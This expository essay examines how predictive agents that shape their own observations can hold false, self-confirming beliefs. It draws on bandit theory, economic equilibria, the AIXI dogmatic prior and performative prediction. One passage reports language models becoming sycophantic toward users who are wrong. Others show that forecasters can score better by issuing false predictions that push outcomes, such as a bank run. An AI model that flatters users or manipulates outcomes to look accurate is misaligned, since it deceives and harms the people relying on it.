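# Do Predictive Agents That Shape Their Own Inputs Drift into Self-Confirming Beliefs?

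## How a predictor comes to shape its own input

A predictive agent forecasts what it will observe and uses the forecasts to decide what to do. Its decisions change what it observes next, so it partly controls the evidence that could prove its forecasts wrong. Suppose a software assistant built on a language model looks up train times through an outside service, and the first few requests time out because the service is briefly overloaded. The assistant writes in its notes that the service is broken and gets train times elsewhere from then on. The service recovers ten minutes later, but the assistant never finds out because it has stopped sending the requests that would reveal this. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a very similar example as an illustration, not as a case recorded in a running system.

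The same worry applies to robots that learn from their own movements, credit models that decide who gets a loan, and language models trained on text that earlier models wrote. Could such a system settle on a false belief and then receive no data that contradicts it?

### The loop

The loop starts with a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what it will observe, including what would follow from actions it might take. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines it as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from one state to the next. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives a functional definition that suits the present question better, in which a world model predicts how the environment may evolve, given the history so far and perhaps some candidate actions. Many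 of those predictions concern actions the agent will never take, and it may never see any evidence about them.

Next the agent acts, which for many predictors means only selecting. For example, a lender's model picks which applicants get loans, and a training pipeline picks which documents go into the next dataset. The agent then receives an observation that depends on both the true state of the world and what the agent did. Finally, the agent updates its model, which guides its next action.

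At time t, the agent holds a belief b_t(s), the probability it gives to the world being in state s after everything it has seen and done. This belief influences the action a_t, the action influences the next observation o_{t+1}, and the agent uses that observation to form b_{t+1}. Unlike an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse, which has no influence on the eclipse, the assistant's forecast about the train service determines whether there will be anything to observe.

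"Belief" here means a probability that a system uses, with no claim about consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers calls such states "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are genuine beliefs, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains. We can test whether the word "belief" is useful for describing language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments) and asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about each case. They then checked whether a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. It ranked those answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time for the most capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. All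 the problems had a yes-or-no unknown, so the result covers only beliefs of that simple kind, which include the belief that a service is broken.

The standard account of how a belief ought to change is Bayesian updating. For a hypothesis h and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | o) = P(o | h) × P(h) / P(o).

Suppose the assistant starts with a 10 percent probability that the service is permanently dead. A dead service always times out, and a busy one times out half the time. After five timeouts, the weight on "dead" is 0.1 and the weight on "busy" is 0.9 × (1/2)^5, or about 0.028, so the probability of "dead" has risen to 78 percent. But this calculation treats the five timeouts as independent evidence. If one overload caused them all, they provide about as much evidence as a single timeout, and the probability should be 18 percent. The mistake need not matter much, because one successful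 request would reduce the probability of "dead" to zero. Without another request, though, the assistant has no new observation to update on, and the probability stays at 78 percent.

Surprisal measures how unexpected an observation was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what it then observed, −log P(o), and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit. For the assistant at 78 percent, one more timeout would carry about 0.17 bits and a successful request about 3.2. An assistant that sends no requests gets neither, and so far as this service goes its surprisal is zero while its belief is wrong. (Hence the suspicion that an agent built only to keep surprisal low would do best to sit in a dark room.)

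Exploration would help. It means choosing an action for what it will reveal and not only for its expected payoff. By the assistant's estimate, a retry has only an 11 percent chance of success, so it is a poor way to answer today's question about trains. But a success would make the service available for every later question.

### How a false belief escapes correction

In the train example, the agent never runs the test, so it is left with a self-confirming belief, which is a false belief that survives because the agent's own behaviour never produces the observations that would contradict it.

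Such beliefs tend to be too pessimistic because of the hot stove effect, which Denrell (2024) explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. People and programs return to options that look good and discover when they have overrated one, but they avoid options that look bad, so they discover less often when they have underrated one. Denrell shows that the bias appears even when a bad impression only reduces sampling. In his example, a learner draws twice from a source with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then draws ten more times if the first average was positive and once more if it was negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, while one of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Over many learners, the final average is −0.141 and about 59 percent end below zero, even though they all calculate their averages correctly. The bias fades with more draws,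 but the assistant that has stopped calling altogether makes no more draws, so its bias remains.

This happens less reliably in people than the arithmetic might suggest. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had participants draw balls from two bags with identical contents, after a rigged opening in which 12 of 16 draws came from one bag. When the draws could win money, participants showed no lasting preference or misjudgement once they chose for themselves, so a skewed start and a free choice are evidently not enough on their own to produce either. Signs of both did appear when the draws could lose money.

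A belief can also escape correction if it is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that becomes true because someone made it or acted on it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then reserves the treatment for patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping. They die sooner than before, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well as it did on the old records.

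That prediction is correct. Patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner, and the gap is wider after the change of policy. But a clinician might wrongly infer from it that treating these patients would have been futile. Testing that inference requires comparing treated and untreated patients with fast-growing tumours, so checking the model's predictions against outcomes will never expose the error, however many patients are included.

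A model can also shape its input through self-generated evidence, which is its own output that it or its successor counts as information about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyzes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from the records of an expert who always knew where the prize was and always opened that box. In those records, a choice of box 1 is perfect evidence that the prize was in box 1. The model then plays without being told where the prize is, and picks a box at random, say box 1. It treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, and assigns probability 1 to the prize being there.

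With θ for the location of the prize, a for the choice and o for what the box turns out to contain, the mistaken update and the correct one are

mistaken: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

correct: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks a choice that the model made itself, without access to what the expert knows. The correct update drops the term P(a | θ) because a random pick gives no information about the prize. The model can learn from the effects of its actions, but not from having taken them.

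The agent becomes certain without good reason, and its belief is true half the time, by luck. If the frog is inside, opening the box exposes the error, because the mistaken formula then gives zero probability to both locations and breaks down. The error is harder to discover when no observation tests the belief, as when a language model writes down a guess and later reads it back as a fact. Developers who train new models on old models' text risk repeating the error on a larger scale, and this practice is the usual setting for what researchers call model collapse.

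One system can produce several of these cases, which makes them easy to confuse. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision alters: who turns up, what those people are like, what the system measures about them, how things turn out for them, or which data go into retraining. Its lending examples cover more than one type. A bank that refuses an applicant labelled "high risk" never finds out whether that person would have repaid, while a bank that lends to the same applicant at a higher interest rate makes default more likely. The first bank could test the label by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse. The second already sees its borrowers' repayments, but it would have to vary the interest rate to learn how many of the defaults the higher rate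 caused.

### What "drift" can mean

People who say that such a system drifts may mean that an early error persists. The assistant's figure of 78 percent, for example, was too high on the first day and is too high by exactly the same amount a year later. "Drift" is a slightly odd word for this, because the figure hasn't changed.

Or they may mean an error that grows. Suppose the assistant rereads its note at the start of each session and treats it as a new report that is twice as likely if the service is dead as if it is not. Its confidence that the service is dead then rises from 78 percent to 88 after one session and 93 after two, though it has had no new contact with the service. Pagan and colleagues describe another way an error can grow, using the example of speech recognition. A product that understands non-native speakers badly loses them as customers, so its later training data come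 mostly from native speakers, and the next version may understand non-native speakers even less well. They also point out that a loop can reduce a bias, so finding a loop does not show whether an error will grow or shrink.

A model can also become narrow while staying correct in the situations the agent usually meets. In *Bad Habits* (2023), Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek trained agents in a maze where a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals gives a reward. Once an agent has learned to take the upper path on green and the lower path on purple, it can forget the signal and choose the goal from its position. This rule is always correct on the agent's usual routes. When the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, agents slid from one path to the other, and their scores dropped because they could no longer choose the right goal. An observer who watched only the ordinary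 runs would have had no reason to call the rule an error.

### Low error on self-chosen data

Engineers usually judge a world model by its average prediction error. When the agent gathers the data itself, that average covers only the situations it chose to visit. If d(x) is the share of its time that the agent spends in situation x, and e(x) is the model's error there, the average is the sum of d(x) × e(x) over all situations. An agent that spends 999 of every 1,000 steps in situations where the error is 0.01, and the remaining step in one where the error is 5, has an average error of about 0.015. If it stops visiting that last situation, the average falls to 0.01, no matter how large the error there is.

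Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, give an example in which an agent almost never takes the action that leads into one region of its environment. The model assigns a reward of 20 to a state in that region where the true reward is negative, but the error adds little to the training loss because the agent so rarely goes there. An agent that plans with this model will go to that state. Its score will suffer, but its model will improve if it keeps learning, because it will observe the true reward. If the model had instead predicted a penalty where there was a reward, the loss would have been just as small, and the agent would have had no reason to visit the state and discover the error.

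Gathering its own data can help an agent correct some errors. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that collected their own experience with agents that learned from the first group's records, across 31 simulated tasks. In a simple maze, only the agent that had gathered its own data reached the goal. The places along its final route had a median of 650 visits in the data. Two agents that learned from the same data developed different habits and wandered into parts of the maze that the data barely covered, and the medians for their routes were 54.5 and 37 visits. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to self-correction, because an agent that acts on a mistaken prediction soon collects the data that fix it. But they measured each agent's prediction error on its own test runs, so the successful agent's low error shows that it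 predicted well along its own route, not that it would predict well elsewhere in the maze. Adding data from deliberate exploration to the records narrowed the gap between the two groups.

A fairer test of a model's accuracy uses situations that the agent did not pick. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compares two world models for a robot, both trained on the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 further episodes. One model's further episodes came from an earlier version of the robot's policy that tried a wider range of things, and the other's came from the final, narrower version. The researchers tested both models on the same held-out episodes, collected across many versions of the policy. The model with the broader data had lower error on both tasks, at every distance into the future that they checked.

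### What each kind of evidence can show

Denrell's theorem applies to any distribution of payoffs, as long as a better first impression leads to a larger second sample. No proof can establish whether a given recruiter or robot samples that way. Conceptual arguments are limited in a similar way. They can show that a theory commits its holders to an odd conclusion, but that may be a fault in the theory and may have little bearing on any machine.

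In a simulation, the programmer knows the truth and can therefore tell a false belief from one that merely looks strange, but the results may depend on the assumptions the programmer chose. Van Amsterdam and colleagues varied the assumptions of their hospital example and found that harmful self-fulfilling predictions did not depend on extreme treatment effects. This makes the problem more plausible but doesn't show how many hospitals have it. Training experiments go further because a researcher can change only the source of the data, train otherwise identical models, and attribute any difference between them to that change. However, the runs are shorter than in ordinary use, and developers in practice mix in other data and checks that an experimenter may have left out on purpose. When agents keep written notes, anyone can read the stored belief and compare it with the facts, though a note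 does not prove that the agent acts on it.

Records from systems in use show what happens at full scale with real people, but they usually lack the outcomes needed to tell whether the system's predictions were wrong. A bank, for example, has no repayment records for the applicants it turned away. An analyst therefore can't tell from its files whether the refusals were mistakes, unless the bank lent to some of those applicants anyway or another lender did and tracked their repayments.

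## Mathematical results on learners who choose what they observe

Economists and computer scientists usually study this problem with models called bandits. A learner repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which pays out at its own fixed rate, and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild used a bandit with two options to model a shop that does not know how customers will respond to two prices. Even if the shop plans its experiments optimally, it may settle permanently on the worse price. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, draw the general lesson from such models that agents can behave optimally and still end up with false beliefs if experimenting is costly.

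### Giving up on the better option

Suppose one option pays 1 unit half the time, and the agent knows this. The other option pays 1 unit 60 percent of the time, but the agent doesn't know that. It starts with a uniform prior, which treats every payout rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures with the unknown option, Bayes' rule gives an estimated payout rate of

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

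The agent picks the unknown option as long as this estimate is at least 0.5, meaning that failures do not outnumber successes. Once failures lead by one, it switches to the known option. Choosing the known option gives no information about the unknown one, so the estimate stays fixed and the agent never switches back.

Let h be the probability that failures ever take the lead. With probability 0.4 the first try fails and the agent quits at once. With probability 0.6 it succeeds, and failures then have to catch up by one to draw level and by one more to lead. Each of those steps has probability h, so

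h = 0.4 + 0.6h².

The solution that applies here is h = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so two in three agents abandon the better option forever. Three in five of those agents abandon it after a single failure, with their estimate stuck at 1/3.

If the unknown option really pays only 40 percent of the time, the same reasoning gives h = 1, so the agent is certain to quit. It does so after five tries on average and loses about half a unit. An agent that overrates the unknown option therefore soon corrects its mistake, but one that underrates it may never do so.

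This is an extreme case of the hot stove effect, because a bad impression here ends the sampling altogether. Jerker Denrell and James March named the effect in 2001 after Mark Twain's description of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too.

A patient agent is less likely to quit wrongly, because it values what it could learn for later rounds. But if it discounts future payoffs at all, a long enough run of early failures will still make it quit. An optimistic prior also helps. If the prior is worth m extra successes, the agent quits only when failures outnumber successes by m + 1, and the chance of wrongly quitting falls to (2/3)^(m+1), or about 13 percent for m = 4. With that prior, however, the agent takes 25 tries on average, rather than five, to give up on an option that really is worse.

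People can fall into similar traps. In *The Limits of Learning* (2018), Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis had participants decide whether to approach or avoid things that might be harmful, and showed them the outcome only if they approached. The danger depended on a combination of features, but many participants settled on a rule that used just one. They then avoided harmless cases along with harmful ones, so they never saw the outcomes that would have shown the rule was too broad. Several changes that the researchers expected to help did not eliminate the trap. Vanlooy and colleagues' participants, who drew balls from two bags to win money, mostly escaped theirs. Perhaps that is because anyone who wonders about a neglected bag can draw from it, while a person with an overly simple rule has to suspect that an ignored feature matters.

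### How common the trap is

The previous example uses convenient numbers, but *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a much broader result. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, read every earlier review of two products, and buy the one that looks better. No customer buys a product just to inform later customers. With some probability, nearly all of them buy the worse product, so the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of customers, T. With the best exploring algorithms, the loss grows only in proportion to log T.

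Earlier proofs relied on every initial review of the better product being bad, which becomes exponentially unlikely as the number of initial reviews grows. The failure probability that Banihashem and colleagues derived shrinks much more slowly. They also found that pessimistic customers do no better, however pessimistic they are, while even a small fraction of sufficiently optimistic customers greatly reduces the loss.

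The bandit example shows why a few optimists help so much. Suppose the agent with the uniform prior shares all its results with an optimist, whose prior is worth four extra successes. When failures outnumber successes by one, the uniform-prior agent stops trying the better option, but it still sees the results as the optimist keeps trying it. Both agents abandon that option for good only if failures outnumber successes by five, so the uniform-prior agent's risk of doing so falls to the optimist's 13 percent.

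Sharing results can work better than sharing beliefs. *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do* (Park and Puranam, 2020) models two managers who repeatedly choose which type of candidate to hire. Managers who averaged their beliefs began to make the same choices, so together they tried fewer types. Managers who instead saw each other's hires and how well those hires performed did better when there were few types, large differences in quality and no time pressure.

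In the results so far, one option's payoff reveals nothing about the other's. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) analyzes the case where it can reveal something. The learner knows a finite list of possible payoff patterns, one of which is true, and always picks the option that looks best under the pattern that fits its data most closely. It can get stuck on an inferior option if the list contains a "decoy", a false pattern in which that option has its true payoff but is better than all the others.

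In the bandit example, the decoy is a world where the known option has a reward rate of 0.5, its true rate, and the unknown option has a rate of 0.4. An agent that keeps choosing the known option sees exactly what it would see in that world. If the agent knew that the two rates add up to 1.1, there would be no decoy, because a rate of 0.5 for the known option would imply 0.6 for the unknown one.

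Slivkins and colleagues proved that without a decoy the learner's expected loss grows only logarithmically. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one sample of each option, then with positive probability it picks the option that is best under the decoy forever. They found decoys in almost all instances of several standard problems, including bandits whose payoffs are a linear function of an option's features. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) accordingly describes failure with positive probability as the typical case for learners that never explore. However, the general theorem's lower bound on the probability of failure is very small.

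### Stable false beliefs

Economists say an agent is in equilibrium when its behaviour and beliefs have stopped changing. In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined the self-confirming equilibrium, which allows for false beliefs. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2021) explain in *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics* that players in such an equilibrium hold beliefs about their opponents that are consistent with play in every situation that comes up, but may be wrong about situations that never do. Each player does what is best given those beliefs. A Nash equilibrium is stricter, because each player's choice must be the best response to what the others would actually do.

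The definition also fits a single agent that faces no other players. The bandit agent that has stopped trying one option correctly predicts that the option it still uses pays off half the time, but it wrongly believes that the other would pay less.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, invent a tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun will not rise without it. They value a day with the ritual at 9 and a day without it at 0, so they always perform it. The sun then rises, which they count as another correct prediction, and their surprisal is zero every morning. If they skipped the ritual once, they would see a sunrise that their model rules out, and in the example they would then adopt the true model. But they are certain of the false model, so they see no value in skipping the ritual to test it.

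Halpern and colleagues contrast the tribe with a colonial governor in India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the number of snakes to fall, but people breed cobras for the money, some escape, and the number rises. He expected a payoff of −1 and gets −5, so he drops the bounty. The governor was as certain of his model as the tribe was of theirs, but acting on it showed him that it was false, whereas the tribe can keep acting on its model without discovering the error. The bandit problem has the same asymmetry, since the governor was too optimistic about an action he tried and the tribe is too pessimistic about one it never tries.

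Halpern and colleagues also model an agent that gives each action some probability of producing a surprise it cannot describe, and assigns a value to being surprised. Such an agent may experiment even when its explicit model predicts no benefit. However, the prospect of a surprise attracts it mainly when its familiar options yield little, so a tribe that is content with 9 a day may keep performing the ritual even if it admits that it might be missing something.

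### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The bandit agent could have learned the true payout rate, since its prior included every rate from 0 to 1. Other agents have misspecified models, meaning that none of the hypotheses they consider is true. Esponda and Pouzo's Berk-Nash equilibrium covers both cases. For a single agent that receives no prior signals, let σ(x) be the share of the time it takes action x, Q(y | x) the true probability of outcome y after that action, and Q_θ(y | x) the probability under hypothesis θ. The misfit of θ is

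K(σ, θ) = Σ_x σ(x) Σ_y Q(y | x) × ln[Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)].

K is the average extra surprisal from predicting with θ instead of the truth. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent believes only hypotheses with the smallest possible K, and its behaviour is optimal given that belief. An action it never takes has σ(x) = 0, so errors about that action add nothing to K. If the true hypothesis is available, the smallest K is zero and the equilibrium is self-confirming. Otherwise, even the best hypothesis may mispredict outcomes that the agent often sees.

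Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with an instructor who praises or criticises students after each performance. Neither affects later performances, which vary at random around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The instructor assumes that the next performance will equal the last one plus some effect of the feedback. Suppose he begins by praising above-average performances and criticising the rest. The criticised performances average about −0.8 and the ones that follow them average 0, so he infers that criticism adds about 0.8. He makes the same mistake with praise and infers that it subtracts about 0.8.

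He then starts to criticise some good performances too, and only the harm to his reputation from undeserved feedback limits this. If that harm is about 1.8 times the size of the performance he misjudges, he ends up criticising everything less than one standard deviation above average, or 84 percent of performances. He sees the results of both actions every day and stays wrong about both. Because he keeps seeing evidence that contradicts his belief, it is not self-confirming in the sense defined earlier. A plot of each performance against the one before would show no relationship, but his model excludes that possibility.

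Tossing a coin to choose between praise and criticism would correct his estimates of their effects, though the rest of his model would still be wrong. But trying both actions is not always enough. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist sells 34 units on average at a price of 2, and 2 units at a price of 10. The monopolist assumes that sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those ranges.

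If the monopolist charges only the low price, the best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price and revenue of 100, so the monopolist wants to raise the price. If it charges only the high price, every best-fitting line predicts more revenue at the low price. In the only equilibrium, it charges the high price one time in 36, expecting 6.7 sales and getting 2. Each time it does so, it brings in 20 instead of the 68 it would have made at the low price. More data from the same mix of prices would not help, because its false line is already the best fit its assumptions allow.

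A learner's behaviour may never settle. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent with two options that each pay half the time. The agent assumes that one option pays 75 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, but doesn't know which is which. After choosing the left option for long enough, it sees payoffs half the time and concludes that the right option must be the one that pays 75 percent. It switches to the right option, eventually concludes by the same reasoning that the left must be better, and keeps switching between the two forever.

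Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to language models. They treat sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, as optimal behaviour for an agent whose model of human feedback does not separate approval from accuracy. Depending on the rewards, such an agent may settle into sycophancy or alternate between sycophancy and honesty. They report that models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, behaved as the theory predicts. This is stronger evidence about the models' behaviour than about their beliefs, since a model could flatter users because training rewarded flattery, without mistaking approval for accuracy.

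The agents in these examples all take their own hypotheses at face value, except Halpern and colleagues' self-doubting one. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, considers players who suspect that all their hypotheses are wrong. Each player holds a set of conjectures consistent with their observations. They judge an action by how badly it could go if the truth differed from those conjectures, giving less weight to larger differences.

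Formenti proves that more informative feedback can remove self-confirming equilibria but never add them. Greater caution can do either. In one of his examples, a player chooses between a certain payoff of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 or 0 depending on an opponent who picks each side half the time. The two options have the same average payoff, and in one Nash equilibrium the player uses both. A cautious player values the gamble at only 0.25 and drops it, so that equilibrium disappears. The theory describes where play settles but not how players learn. Still, for an agent like the one in the bandit example, this kind of caution would favour the known option, from which the agent learns nothing.

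### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that even an agent that is neither simple nor limited to narrow hypotheses can fail. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. AIXI gives some probability to every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Its prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is roughly the programming language used to describe the environments.

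For an agent that only predicts a sequence, that choice matters little. If a computable rule generates the sequence, the predictor makes a limited number of mistakes and then gets everything right. AIXI also learns to predict the results of its actions, but in general it does not learn what would follow from actions it never takes.

Leike and Hutter exploited this gap. Pick any computable policy π, meaning a rule that selects an action after every possible history. It could be a silly one, such as always pressing the left button. Now take an ordinary universal prior ξ and construct an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call that outcome "hell". The dogmatic prior mixes the two:

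ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number and rewards lie between 0 and 1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. The weight on ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), which for ε = 0.01 is about 99 percent. Departing from π is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or just under 0.01. As long as following π promises more than 0.01, AIXI's best action is to keep following it.

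AIXI assigns the true environment positive probability throughout and always applies Bayes' rule correctly. Unlike the tribe, it is not certain that the danger is real, but it avoids the test because the expected loss is too high. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture ξ, so the result does not depend on ξ being in the class.

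Leike and Hutter built this prior on purpose, and their theorem gives no reason to think that an agent would acquire one by accident. It does rule out a general guarantee that AIXI will do well whatever universal prior it starts with. They mention possible remedies, including an added exploration component, optimism, and agents that seek knowledge for its own sake. (Active inference also rewards expected information when an agent plans.)

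### What it takes to reach the truth

Sometimes ordinary behaviour provides enough evidence to learn the truth. Wu and colleagues studied players who repeatedly update a shared belief about an unknown quantity, such as drivers who rely on a navigation app's estimates of travel times. They assumed that the quantity has finitely many possible values and that the initial belief rules none of them out. If play would settle down under a fixed belief, beliefs and play both settle down with probability 1. Players are sure to learn the truth from every starting point only if every equilibrium produces data that distinguish the true value from all the others. If everyone avoids one road in some equilibrium, the app may never collect data showing that the road is fast.

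Varied circumstances can also replace deliberate exploration. In a bandit where each round brings a different customer, the best option may differ between customers, so the learner ends up trying more options. Slivkins and colleagues found that a learner that never deliberately explores succeeds if customers are diverse enough and payoffs depend linearly on their features. If the only assumption is that similar customers and options have similar payoffs, such a learner fails in almost all instances.

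When behaviour and variety do not supply the evidence, the learner has to explore. In the bandit example, the agent loses far less by exploring than by wrongly quitting the unknown option, which loses it about 100,000 units over a million rounds. With a uniform prior, it has a two-in-three chance of quitting, so its expected loss is about 67,000 units. Adding 28 successes to the prior reduces this expected loss to less than one unit. If the unknown option succeeds only 40 percent of the time, an agent with this prior tries it about 145 times before giving up and loses about 14.5 units.

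But the optimism must grow with the time horizon T. For ten million rounds, the agent would need about six more imaginary successes to keep the expected loss equally small. Banihashem and colleagues found the same pattern. Any fixed level of optimism leaves a loss proportional to T, and only optimism that grows with log T reduces this to logarithmic growth.

Even when total losses from experimentation are low, they can fall unfairly on some users. Slivkins and colleagues point out that the user who receives an experimental choice bears the risk, while most of the benefit goes to later users. A platform also cannot force customers to try a product they expect to dislike.

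Exploration has limits even when an agent is willing to give up reward for it. It did not help the monopolist, whose assumptions excluded the truth. The bandit calculations also assume that payout rates stay fixed, which is false when a prediction changes the outcome it is about. And they assume that a bad try loses only one payoff and leaves every option open. A single try can put an agent in Leike and Hutter's "hell", where it loses all future reward, and an agent that plays safe cannot learn from its observations whether that danger is real.

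## Mathematical results on predictions that change their own outcome

In a bandit problem, the learner's beliefs don't change any option's payout rate. But a bank's forecast can change a loan applicant's risk of default. If the bank forecasts a high risk and charges more interest, default becomes more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative because they change the data on which the forecaster is later scored.

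Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public can react in ways that make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it.

### Stable and optimal predictions

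Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using that model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on case z, Perdomo and colleagues define its performative risk as

PR(θ) = E_{z ~ D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ),

which is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data it has brought about, so retraining on those data gives the same model back. The two can differ because a rival model, once in use, would have produced different data.

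Suppose a bank forecasts a default risk p for a group of similar applicants and sets its interest rate accordingly, and the true risk then becomes

q = 0.1 + 0.6p.

A bank that starts with a forecast of 0 sees 10 percent of its borrowers default. It retrains, forecasts 10 percent, and sees 16 percent default. The next two rounds of retraining bring default rates of 19.6 and 21.8 percent. Each round removes two-fifths of the remaining distance to 25 percent. A forecast of 25 percent leads to a default rate of 25 percent, so it is both stable and accurate.

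Retraining settles down here because the default rate moves by less than the forecast does. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β,

where ε limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the model's settings, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. With squared error, the loan example has γ = β = 2 and ε = 0.6, so the condition holds. If ε is as large as γ/β, retraining may never converge. A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes similar results for generative models that train on their own data, provided the generated share is small enough.

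The accurate forecast does not give the bank its best score, however. The expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p²,

which rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1. The bank therefore scores best by forecasting 0, even though 10 percent of its borrowers will then default. Its expected loss is 0.10, compared with 0.1875 for the accurate forecast. This loss is the sum of q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and (q − p)², which measures how wrong the forecast is. Forecasting 0 adds 0.01 of error but cuts the unpredictability from 0.1875 to 0.09.

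In this group, the false forecast happens to help borrowers, who default less often. In a riskier group, where the true risk is 0.3 + 0.6p, the accurate forecast is 75 percent, but forecasting 100 percent scores best and raises the default rate to 90 percent. Forecasts score better under squared error when outcomes are easy to predict, whether or not those outcomes are desirable. A forecaster with less influence gains less from a false forecast, since Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between stable and optimal settings is at most proportional to ε.

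### Several accurate predictions, or none

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all accurate once the newspaper publishes them. But if the forecast deviates even slightly from 60 percent, retraining moves it further away. A forecast that starts at 55 percent ends up at 10, and one that starts at 65 ends up at 90.

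The 90 percent forecast is a self-fulfilling prediction. If the editors concluded that the bank was doomed whatever they published, they would be wrong, because a forecast of 10 percent would probably have saved it. But their records contain no such forecast, so that belief would be self-confirming.

Squared error does not favour the better outcome either. The accurate forecasts of 10 and 90 percent both have an expected loss of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain has the lowest expected loss, 0.054, because it raises the probability of a run to 94.6 percent.

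Data can also be misleading if it covers only some of the people who react to a prediction. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how well a model can learn about an app's potential users from its existing users when both groups respond to the model's predictions. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the developers' data. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the size of the resulting error and find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

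Sometimes no single forecast is accurate. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that predicts a route will be the fastest, after which so many drivers take it that it becomes congested. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case, in which an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below one half. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

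A forecaster can partly get around this by randomising. In the extreme case, it could choose with equal probability between a forecast just below one half and one just above. The event would happen half the time, so the forecasts would be right on average, but the low forecasts and the high forecasts would each be wrong when checked separately. Perdomo proves that efficient algorithms can find forecasts that pass a wide range of accuracy tests, however people react to them.

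Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass all such tests and still have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose a forecast above one half makes an event certain, a forecast below one half makes it impossible, and a forecast of exactly one half gives it a probability of one half. Always forecasting one half then matches the event's true probability, but its expected squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 1 would have no error.

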